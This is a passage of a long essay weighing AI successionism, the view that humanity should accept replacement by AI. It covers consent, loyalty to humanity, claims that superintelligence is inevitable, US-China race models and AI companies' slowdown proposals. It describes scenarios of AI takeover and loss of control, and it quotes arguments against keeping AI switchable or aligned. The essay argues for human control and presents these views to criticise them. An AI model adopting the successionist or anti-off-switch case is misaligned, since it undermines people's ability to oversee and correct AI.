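Now suppose that every islander refuses, and the visitors secretly put a contraceptive in the water. A century later the island looks just as it would have if the islanders had agreed. The same happy visitors live there, and no islander has died early. The islanders grieved at being childless, but their sorrow is small beside the happiness of all the generations of visitors still to come.

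Almost everyone would call the secret version a terrible crime, though it would be nearly as good as the open one if total well-being were all that mattered. The islanders had a right to decide whether to have children and who would get their home, and being happier gave the visitors no authority to decide for them. Killing the islanders would be even worse, because someone killed at 30 loses decades she was counting on, and creating a happier stranger does nothing to make up for her loss.

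Alexander reaches a similar view by imagining a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are, who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with humanity. He doesn't think this would be speciesist, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He puts basic rights to life, liberty and property first. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, they are less superior to us than they think.

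One could object that we have strong feelings about invaders because resistance used to deter the next attack, so those feelings might mislead us about an event that happens only once. That may explain some of the urge to fight, but it doesn't explain our reaction to the island, where nobody fights and the islanders don't know what is happening to them.

The version in which the islanders are willing is harder to condemn. The children they never have can't be victims, because those children never exist. Something may still be lost when the last speaker of the language dies, but the islanders have considered that loss and accepted it. Someone who believes that humanity has a duty to continue could still say they chose wrongly, while others would think the choice was theirs to make and a generous one.

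Humanity as a whole couldn't give that kind of consent. Some of the 8.2 billion people now alive would certainly refuse, and a majority vote to end the species wouldn't obviously bind the minority. Shiller's slow decline avoids force, but if every couple had one child, halving each generation, it would take about 33 generations, or 1,000 years, to get from 8.2 billion people to one. After the first century or so, everyone alive would have been born into the decline. Each generation would have to agree again, and humanity would carry on if enough people decided to have bigger families, which Shiller says nobody should stop them from doing.

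Worried insiders, by contrast, describe a replacement that a few companies could bring about within years, and nobody has asked the people it would affect. In polling that autumn, most Americans said they wanted AI kept under human control. A successionist who takes consent seriously should want those companies to stop.

### Children who outlive their parents

Successionists often compare AIs to children. Parents don't usually resent being outlived, and many hope their children will surpass them. If AI comes out of human culture and learns from human writing, perhaps people should feel the same way about it.

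Children don't normally kill their parents, though; they inherit after their parents die of something else. A couple who knew that their baby would one day murder the whole family wouldn't be consoled by having a capable heir. Moravec's phrase about bowing out sounds gentle because it describes something ageing parents do anyway, whereas AI might push out people who are young and healthy.

Parents also shape what their children value. AI developers have more control in some ways, since they choose a model's training data and which of its answers to reward. But parents have an easier job, because a baby is born ready to love whoever feeds it, feels pain much as its parents do, and can't do serious harm for years. Developers have to instill concern for others in a machine that may have none of these traits, and they might not find out that they've failed until the machine is very powerful.

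Sutton told The Wall Street Journal that wanting to be able to switch off an AI is like wanting a button that turns off a misbehaving child. Such a button would be monstrous, but parents do stop toddlers from playing with knives, and police officers restrain adults who attack people. Society can give children their freedom at 18 because no 18-year-old can overpower everyone else. If AIs turn out to have feelings, switching one off may become a serious moral matter and gentler restraints would be worth finding, but that wouldn't mean nobody should be able to restrain them.

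The comparison is most misleading about whose property is being given away. A mother can leave her daughter everything she owns, but a company that built humanity's successor would be giving away what belongs to everyone. It would be like a couple deciding that their gifted child should have all the neighbors' houses.

Danaher offers a better version of the comparison in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful. He draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asked how people would live if they learned that nobody would be born after them. Scheffler thought that much of what they did, such as looking for a cure for cancer or writing novels, would come to seem pointless, because people depend more than they realize on having successors. Danaher thinks artificial offspring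 could be successors in the same sense.

This is a good reason to want artificial descendants if there would otherwise be no one, but it is also compatible with wanting human descendants to continue alongside them.

### Siding with one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, AI researcher Nina Panickssery says she would choose a future for our actual descendants even if it spread more slowly and contained fewer "utils", or units of well-being. She doesn't claim that humans are worth more than any possible machine. She compares her preference to loving her family. She wouldn't let someone sterilize her relatives and replace them with smarter and kinder people, and she doesn't think she needs a theory of value to justify that.

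She accepts gradual change. Humans descend from apes, and she doesn't regret it, because each generation had and raised the next. She contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which some chimpanzees kept llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and took over the planet. The world might have ended up just as happy, but the chimpanzees would have had every reason to object. She would support building a worthy successor if human extinction were almost certain anyway. She rejects only the idea that people should choose to be replaced because the replacement is better.

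Racists also talk about loyalty to their own kind, which is an obvious objection to favoring humanity. But racism is wrong mostly because of what it leads people to do to others, such as denying them jobs or votes. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter instead of a cleverer child next door, but he may not push the other child off a bridge to get his daughter a school place. This kind of partiality would allow people to decline to hand the world over to digital minds, but not to torture them or create a race of them to serve as slaves.

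The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined fair-minded, benevolent aliens who know more than we do and conclude, for good reasons, that the world would be better without us. If someone then argued that humans should help bring that about, Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He held that humans weren't bound to adopt any view from outside humanity, so loyalty to humanity was unlike loyalty to a race.

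Loyalty to one's own kind can't settle everything, because if humans may favor humans, AIs may presumably favor AIs, and the AIs might be stronger. Limits on partiality therefore matter, and people would be wise to observe those limits themselves before they meet minds that can ignore them. Not everyone feels the loyalty that Panickssery describes, either. Some people say they care no more about humans living 10,000 years from now than about artificial minds living then, since neither would have much in common with them.

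Carlsmith, who became well known among people worried about AI takeover for his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, has tried to take both concerns seriously. His 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* opens with Timothy Treadwell, who spent 13 summers living gently among grizzly bears in Alaska before one killed and ate him. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness, and he thinks AIs might be fellow creatures whom people could wrong terribly. But Treadwell's affection didn't make the bear any safer, and treating AIs well doesn't guarantee that they will treat us well.

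Carlsmith also sees a danger in the opposite attitude. If unfamiliar values are so threatening that humans must control the entire future, any group of humans could use the same reasoning against other humans whose values differ from theirs. People with very different ideals have often shared a country by respecting one another's lives, property and freedom, and Carlsmith hopes that humans and AIs could share the future in a similar way. An AI that killed everyone would be breaking those rules, so people can oppose it without claiming that only human values deserve a place in the future.

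### What people might choose to become

Samuel thinks successionism appeals to people partly because its critics don't offer an attractive alternative. The usual alternative is humanism, which holds that people can and should make their own lives go well instead of waiting for God to rescue them. Pope Leo's recent encyclical urges people "to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Samuel describes a common form of humanism that accepts technology for curing disease but not for enhancing the species. She finds it inadequate because humans have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed our diet and so reshaped our jaws.

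She wants a new humanism that helps people decide which changes to accept and which to refuse. That seems like the right question, and successionists deserve some credit for asking it when most people would prefer not to. But under their answer, humans would no longer make that decision. At the New York gathering, a biologist told her that people should merge with AI and then let the AI direct both its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group to make it through.

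Alexander doubts that merging with AI would help anyone stay in charge. He thinks that by the time merging was possible, the human half would probably add nothing, as is already true in chess. Connecting a brain to AI is also much harder than putting a calculator in someone's head. Rewiring every part of the brain might leave it unclear whose brain it was.

He is open to a future that isn't human. In his hopeful scenario, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy while people stay on Earth or gradually die out, and their successors remember humanity fondly and make art. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would be most willing to accept a successor if it were clearly conscious, consisted of many separate individuals, cared about things like art and philosophy, and didn't take over by force. He doesn't expect such a successor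 to appear by default.

According to Samuel, successionists argue that it is wrong even to align AI with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. That makes sense only if AIs would become good without anyone's help, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a strong reason to doubt that they would. Alexander points out that making a successor that people could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. Someone who hopes for the happy outcome he describes has as much reason as Musk to want that work finished before anyone builds the successor.

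## The argument that it cannot be stopped

Whether people should welcome a successor would hardly matter if they were going to get one anyway. Richard Sutton, who thinks of AIs as humanity's children, believes they are. In a 2025 interview he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and he gave an argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government that speaks for all of it, and no consensus about how to run the world.
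2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel agreed with all four, but each is less certain than it sounds.

Stopping one technology takes much less agreement than running the world, so the lack of a world government doesn't make it impossible. In 1987, during the Cold War, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. It helped that a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Nothing could easily substitute for superintelligence, but only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and they depend on chips from a handful of factories. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity's ability to act together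 isn't fixed, and that a better coordinated civilization could choose which technologies to pursue.

Sutton predicts that researchers will understand intelligence and then go beyond the human level. Both predictions assume that nobody will stop them, so they depend on his claim that nobody can. If researchers aren't stopped, they seem likely to go beyond the human level. Game-playing programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best human players, and Patel pointed out that AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo, which was already superhuman, every time.

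Researchers may not need to understand intelligence before they build minds more capable than their own. Sutton thinks people are entering an age of design, in which they build minds whose workings they understand. He thinks they should be proud of this. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are growing minds that nobody understands. If they are right, succession could come sooner than Sutton's argument requires, and people would have less reason to be proud.

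The claim that the most intelligent beings gain power describes humans' position among animals better than it describes who holds power among humans. Physicists built the atomic bomb, but politicians decided what to do with it. A superintelligence with no aims of its own might likewise make its owners powerful instead of itself. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between physicists and politicians is tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, and that competition would push owners to hand over more and more decisions. That seems plausible over centuries, but it depends on what AIs want and what people delegate, as well as on how intelligent the AIs are.

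### What would still be undecided

Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that succession would be good. Sutton told Patel that it could have good or bad outcomes, and his conclusion would include a future in which enhanced descendants of today's humans remain in charge. He encourages people to feel proud of AIs as their offspring, but says that how they feel is a choice.

Patel replied that kinship doesn't make it safe to hand over power. The Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about leaving them the world. Similarly, a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the change is inevitable, because people can't freely accept something they couldn't refuse.

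The four steps also don't establish when superintelligence would arrive, and the timing matters even if its arrival is inevitable. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2028, researchers would have 12 more years to work on alignment, and governments 12 more years to prepare.

### Whether people can steer technology

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than Sutton in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company meant to automate all work.

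People who make this argument point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that companies still use to smelt aluminum. Civilizations converge too. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met people who also had irrigation, tax collectors and professional soldiers, even though the two groups' histories had been separate for over 10,000 years.

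Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, uses the Aztecs as a counterexample to those who cite them as evidence that technology can't be stopped. The Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but they didn't use it for transport. Roman builders made a durable concrete that later builders couldn't reproduce for nearly two millennia. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor won't stop an invention, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens when a whole society doesn't want the invention, or when the few groups able to make it agree not to.

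Barnett and colleagues reply that bans fail when a technology offers a large, quick advantage and has no substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas. They have also held back from cloning humans, where any competitive advantage would take decades to appear.

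Drago objects that nothing could refute this theory. If people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can always say that the advantage wasn't large enough. To make the theory testable, they would have to say in advance which technologies nobody could resist. Barnett and colleagues do make that prediction about AI, but by the time anyone could check it, it would be too late to act on the answer.

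People who argue that AI development cannot be stopped use nuclear weapons as their main example, but the record is more mixed than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine do today. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Restraint came too late to prevent the bomb from being built, but it affected how many governments had nuclear weapons and what they did with them.

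Countries may break agreements that nobody can check, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret program. Restraint worked better in gene-splicing, where leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments in 1974. Most of the work resumed after scientists agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. But those scientists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

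AI is easier to monitor than germs in one respect, because training the largest models takes enormous data centers. That advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 4.5 (1.5 × 3) every year. After five years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $5 million. A pause would slow both trends, since AI companies drive much of the progress, but probably wouldn't end them. A permanent ban would therefore be much harder to enforce than a delay.

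Drago wants to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of banning any of them. Governments supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and he thinks people could do the same for AI that assists workers. Barnett and colleagues expect fully automatic machines to eventually outcompete AI that assists workers, because a robot that cleans a room alone isn't limited by a person's speed. Unlike solar power, AI that needs a human partner might never become cheap enough to compete, but subsidies could still delay full automation.

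Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they think full automation will bring cures that greatly extend people's lives. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points, since 0.73% of 8.2 billion people is about 60 million. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

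Someone can also accept the inevitability without sharing the optimism. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is a technological determinist and worries about AI for that reason. If governments stop needing their citizens' labor, keller sees little reason to expect those citizens to live well.

### Predictions that help themselves come true

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat Adams as a forerunner of Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that people could be more certain that superhuman intelligence was coming than of how it would arrive.

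Fisher and Severini separate people who think AI is certain to transform society from those, like Bostrom, who think it likely. Bostrom's view depends on technology continuing to advance and on superintelligence being physically possible, and nobody can guarantee either. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is largely about how history works, so technical experts have less authority over it than they seem to. Progress over the past two years has made Bostrom's view much easier to defend, but it has not made the transformation certain. If people have a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, they lose that chance by treating the catastrophe as inevitable.

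They also point out that believing in AI's transformative power creates pressure to develop it first. A bank run works in a similar way. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and their withdrawals cause it to fail. Each depositor may be acting sensibly, since those who wait while others withdraw could lose their deposits. Companies and governments that expect someone to build superintelligence likewise have a reason to hurry.

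### If we stop, others will not

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the race argument in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

A simple game shows why this argument is persuasive. The United States and China each choose to stop or to race. In each box, the first number is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to China, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

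| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is better either way, and China can reason the same way. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

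The numbers are based on the assumption that the winner controls the AI it has built. If both countries instead believe that the winner will lose control of its AI, with disastrous results for everyone, then every box in which anyone races becomes 0, 0. Only the box where both stop is still worth 3 to each. Racing then never helps the United States, because it does better by stopping if China stops and gets 0 either way if China races.

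This wouldn't guarantee peace, because a country that expects its rival to race has nothing to gain by stopping alone. Both sides would also be tempted to race again if each believed that only the other would lose control. An American official who trusts American engineers and distrusts Chinese ones has even more reason to race than before, and his Chinese counterpart may likewise trust only Chinese engineers.

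### When stopping is in a country's own interest

In reality nobody is certain that the winner would lose control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice with probabilities. A country that wins safely gets 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*. A country that pauses takes no risk of losing control but is less likely to win. One that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. Its expected result is:

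P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *s* is the country's chance of staying in control if it wins (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races), and *r* is the same chance for its rival.

Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a contest where the winner gets everything, so *W* is 1. In the model's version with low technological uncertainty, racing against a rival that has paused raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth about 0.182 − 0.123*C*, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 9.

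| Cost of losing control (*C*) | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Above about 9 | Both pause |

A *C* of 9 means that the gap between a safe defeat and losing control is nine times the gap between a safe victory and a safe defeat. A government that thought losing control would kill all its citizens might well put *C* that high. In the middle range, the countries no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Each wants to pause as long as the other does, so inspections and trust could be enough to stop the race.

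A large lead changes the result. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 90% of the time. Its best choice is to pause once *C* is above about 1, even if its rival races. But the rival can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races until *C* is above about 3.7. When *C* is between these values, the leader pauses and the rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

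Promising to share the benefits would also help. If a country that acted safely but lost the race still got 30% of the prize, the thresholds for evenly matched countries would fall from about 1.6 and 9 to about 0.8 and 6. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

The model makes pausing look easier than it is. In the model, if both countries pause, one of them still wins and gets a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. "Pausing" therefore means developing superintelligence slowly and successfully, which nobody yet knows how to do. The 15% is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues derive from surveys of researchers, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out additional countries, domestic politics and the possibility that the loser later builds its own superintelligence.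 Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Still, their result refutes the claim that self-interest always requires racing. How governments act depends on how bad they think losing control would be, and Bessent's remark suggests that he is thinking mainly about losing to China.

### Attempts to slow down

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose 2025 essay *AI 2027* described a dangerous race to superintelligence, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow its arrival. Axios' *First look* reports that they want the United States and China to agree to a slowdown each could verify, with several companies in several countries advancing gradually. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, so that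 outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said good recommendations were still worth making even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

Some companies have started to listen a little. In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

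Pachocki then proposed that the whole industry adopt limits based partly on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A model that typically gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower score. Companies would agree not to let their models' perplexity fall below a given score until they could understand and monitor the models well enough.

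On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea of limiting how much smarter than people AI can get. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

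The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short. If models' time horizons double every four months, those horizons grow by about 27% in six weeks.

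Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that perplexity would work as a limit by itself. Perplexity measures only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability at science and coding comes from a later stage of reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for good results. Kaplan thinks the limit would be easy to game, because a company could keep its model's perplexity above it and do more reinforcement learning instead, and that it would push companies to do so.

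Someone other than the companies would also need to check compliance with any limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal systems and data. That access could help build the trust that makes pausing worthwhile in Roussel's model. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, is more suspicious. He said on X that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against proposals for compulsory outside audits.

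None of these steps would stop superintelligence, and an agreement between two American companies wouldn't bind a Chinese one. But companies with billions of dollars at stake have delayed training and withheld a model, so it is hard to argue that nobody can affect the pace of development.

### The idle argument

Some people conclude that trying to change the outcome is pointless. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the idle argument. In Cicero's version, in *On Fate*, a sick man considers whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one, and the same is true if he is fated not to recover. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

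Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate, but he answered this argument by saying that fate can include the means as well as the end. The sick man may be fated to recover because he will call a doctor. Even if he will recover, it doesn't follow that he would have recovered without one. Similarly, it might have been fated that King Laius would have a son, Oedipus, but not that he would have one whether or not he slept with a woman.

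The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Humanity may keep control of its future because people worked on alignment, passed laws or refused to build certain machines, and it may lose control partly because too many people thought such work was useless. Barnett and colleagues write that technology will follow roughly the same course "regardless of what choices we make now". To support that claim, they need evidence that different choices would lead to roughly the same outcome, not just a prediction that companies will automate all work.

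Chrysippus's argument also answers one of Drago's criticisms of Barnett and colleagues. Drago says that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything for it, yet Mechanize is hiring. Its founders could reply that automation is inevitable partly because people like them will work on it. That reply is consistent, but it makes inevitability much less comforting, because if automation comes about through people's choices, those people share responsibility for the result.

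Chrysippus did not deny that effort is sometimes useless. A man who falls from an aircraft without a parachute can't slow his fall by flapping his arms. We need evidence to tell whether work on AI is equally useless or can help, as calling a doctor can. One person's work probably has a tiny effect, but the stakes are large. If a thousand people together lowered the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, they would save 820,000 lives on average, or 820 each. They could also make things worse, for example by inventing a safety method that lets companies build dangerous systems sooner.

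Sutton recommends a milder resignation. He told Patel that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that they do better to work on their own goals and look after their families than to try to control the universe. That is sensible advice for someone who would otherwise lie awake worrying, but people can't look after their families if everyone dies, and people with little individual influence have changed governments by acting together.

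### Dread and dignity

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in a 2023 podcast interview that AI terrified and depressed him, and that he thought about it practically every day. He had long doubted that programs like today's language models could come close to human thought, and their success had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He wasn't sure that AI would destroy humanity, but he feared that it would make people seem very small and become as incomprehensible to them as people are to cockroaches.

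Hofstadter didn't rely on the idle argument, which is a bad reason for such dread. Part of what upset him had already happened, since machines had done things he had thought would require a much more human-like mind. Alignment work could not undo that. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence might leave him feeling that human thought was less special than he had believed. His grief could be reasonable without giving others a reason to stop trying to keep people in charge.

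Yudkowsky came much closer to despair but still told people to keep working. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay saying that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would now aim to help humanity "die with dignity". Publishing on April Fools' Day let him leave it unclear how much he was joking. He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of those odds earns one "bit" of dignity.

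Raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the first saves 8.2 million people on average and the second nearly 1.4 billion. The logarithm also gives people an achievable goal when they think they will probably lose, and it discourages them from gambling everything on a desperate scheme. Yudkowsky warned readers not to abandon ordinary ethics, and not to cheer themselves up by assuming one unlikely piece of good luck after another.

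His advice fits Chrysippus's answer, because he treats failure as likely but thinks effort still matters. Telling people they will almost certainly die may not be a good way to get them to help, though. Some may work harder, while others may give up or, like the depositors in a bank run, bring about what they fear. Yudkowsky would probably reply that he should say what he believes anyway. By 2025 he and Soares were calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence in their book, whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the disaster as conditional.

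### Why people come to welcome it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) thinks the idea that AI should replace humanity spreads partly because it relieves distress, such as that of people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. Nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so they feel a painful conflict between what they believe and what they do. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history, and find all of this hard to reconcile with their experience that technology usually makes life better.

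The idea that AIs are humanity's worthy children removes the conflict for the builder, who can again see himself as a hero on the right side of history and expect a good future. The idea can arise without anyone inventing it to deceive him, because people try out many combinations of old ideas and tend to repeat those that relieve the most distress. Believing that the outcome is inevitable also helps, since nobody can then blame him for it. Kulveit notes that there are more common ways to resolve the same conflict, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better if the good guys build AI first.

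Kulveit's account predicts that successionism should appeal more to people who work close to powerful AI, and that its appeal should grow as such AI comes nearer. A survey could look for that pattern, but the pattern could also appear because people who already like the idea of a successor may be more inclined to work on AI. Researchers would learn more by following the same people for several years. If he is right, those who feel the most conflict should be the most likely to become successionists, and their distress should fall when they do.

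Researchers could test the cause more directly by asking some AI developers to read a strong case that their work endangers everyone, and others to read something neutral, then seeing whether the first group finds arguments for replacement more convincing. A third group that read the same warning along with a credible plan for preventing the danger should feel less need for such arguments than the first. Moravec already does not fit Kulveit's explanation well, since he welcomed mind children in the 1980s, before fear of AI was common among AI developers.

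Even a successful test of Kulveit's account of why successionism spreads wouldn't refute successionism, because people can believe something only because they can't bear the alternative and still be right. Kulveit says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his account would work equally well if it were true. Critics would still have to answer Shiller's argument about future generations, for example, whatever made people receptive to it.

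People who fear AI also have motives for their beliefs. Believing in a danger that most people overlook can make someone feel important, and it can bring friends, a job and a sense of purpose. Near-certainty of doom can even be comforting, because further bad news is not much of a shock and nobody can be blamed for failing at something impossible. Sceptics have the comfort of thinking that little will change. Kulveit suggests that people should be wary when a surprising answer to the problem of AI makes them the hero, which is good advice for anyone who concludes that only they and their friends can save the world.
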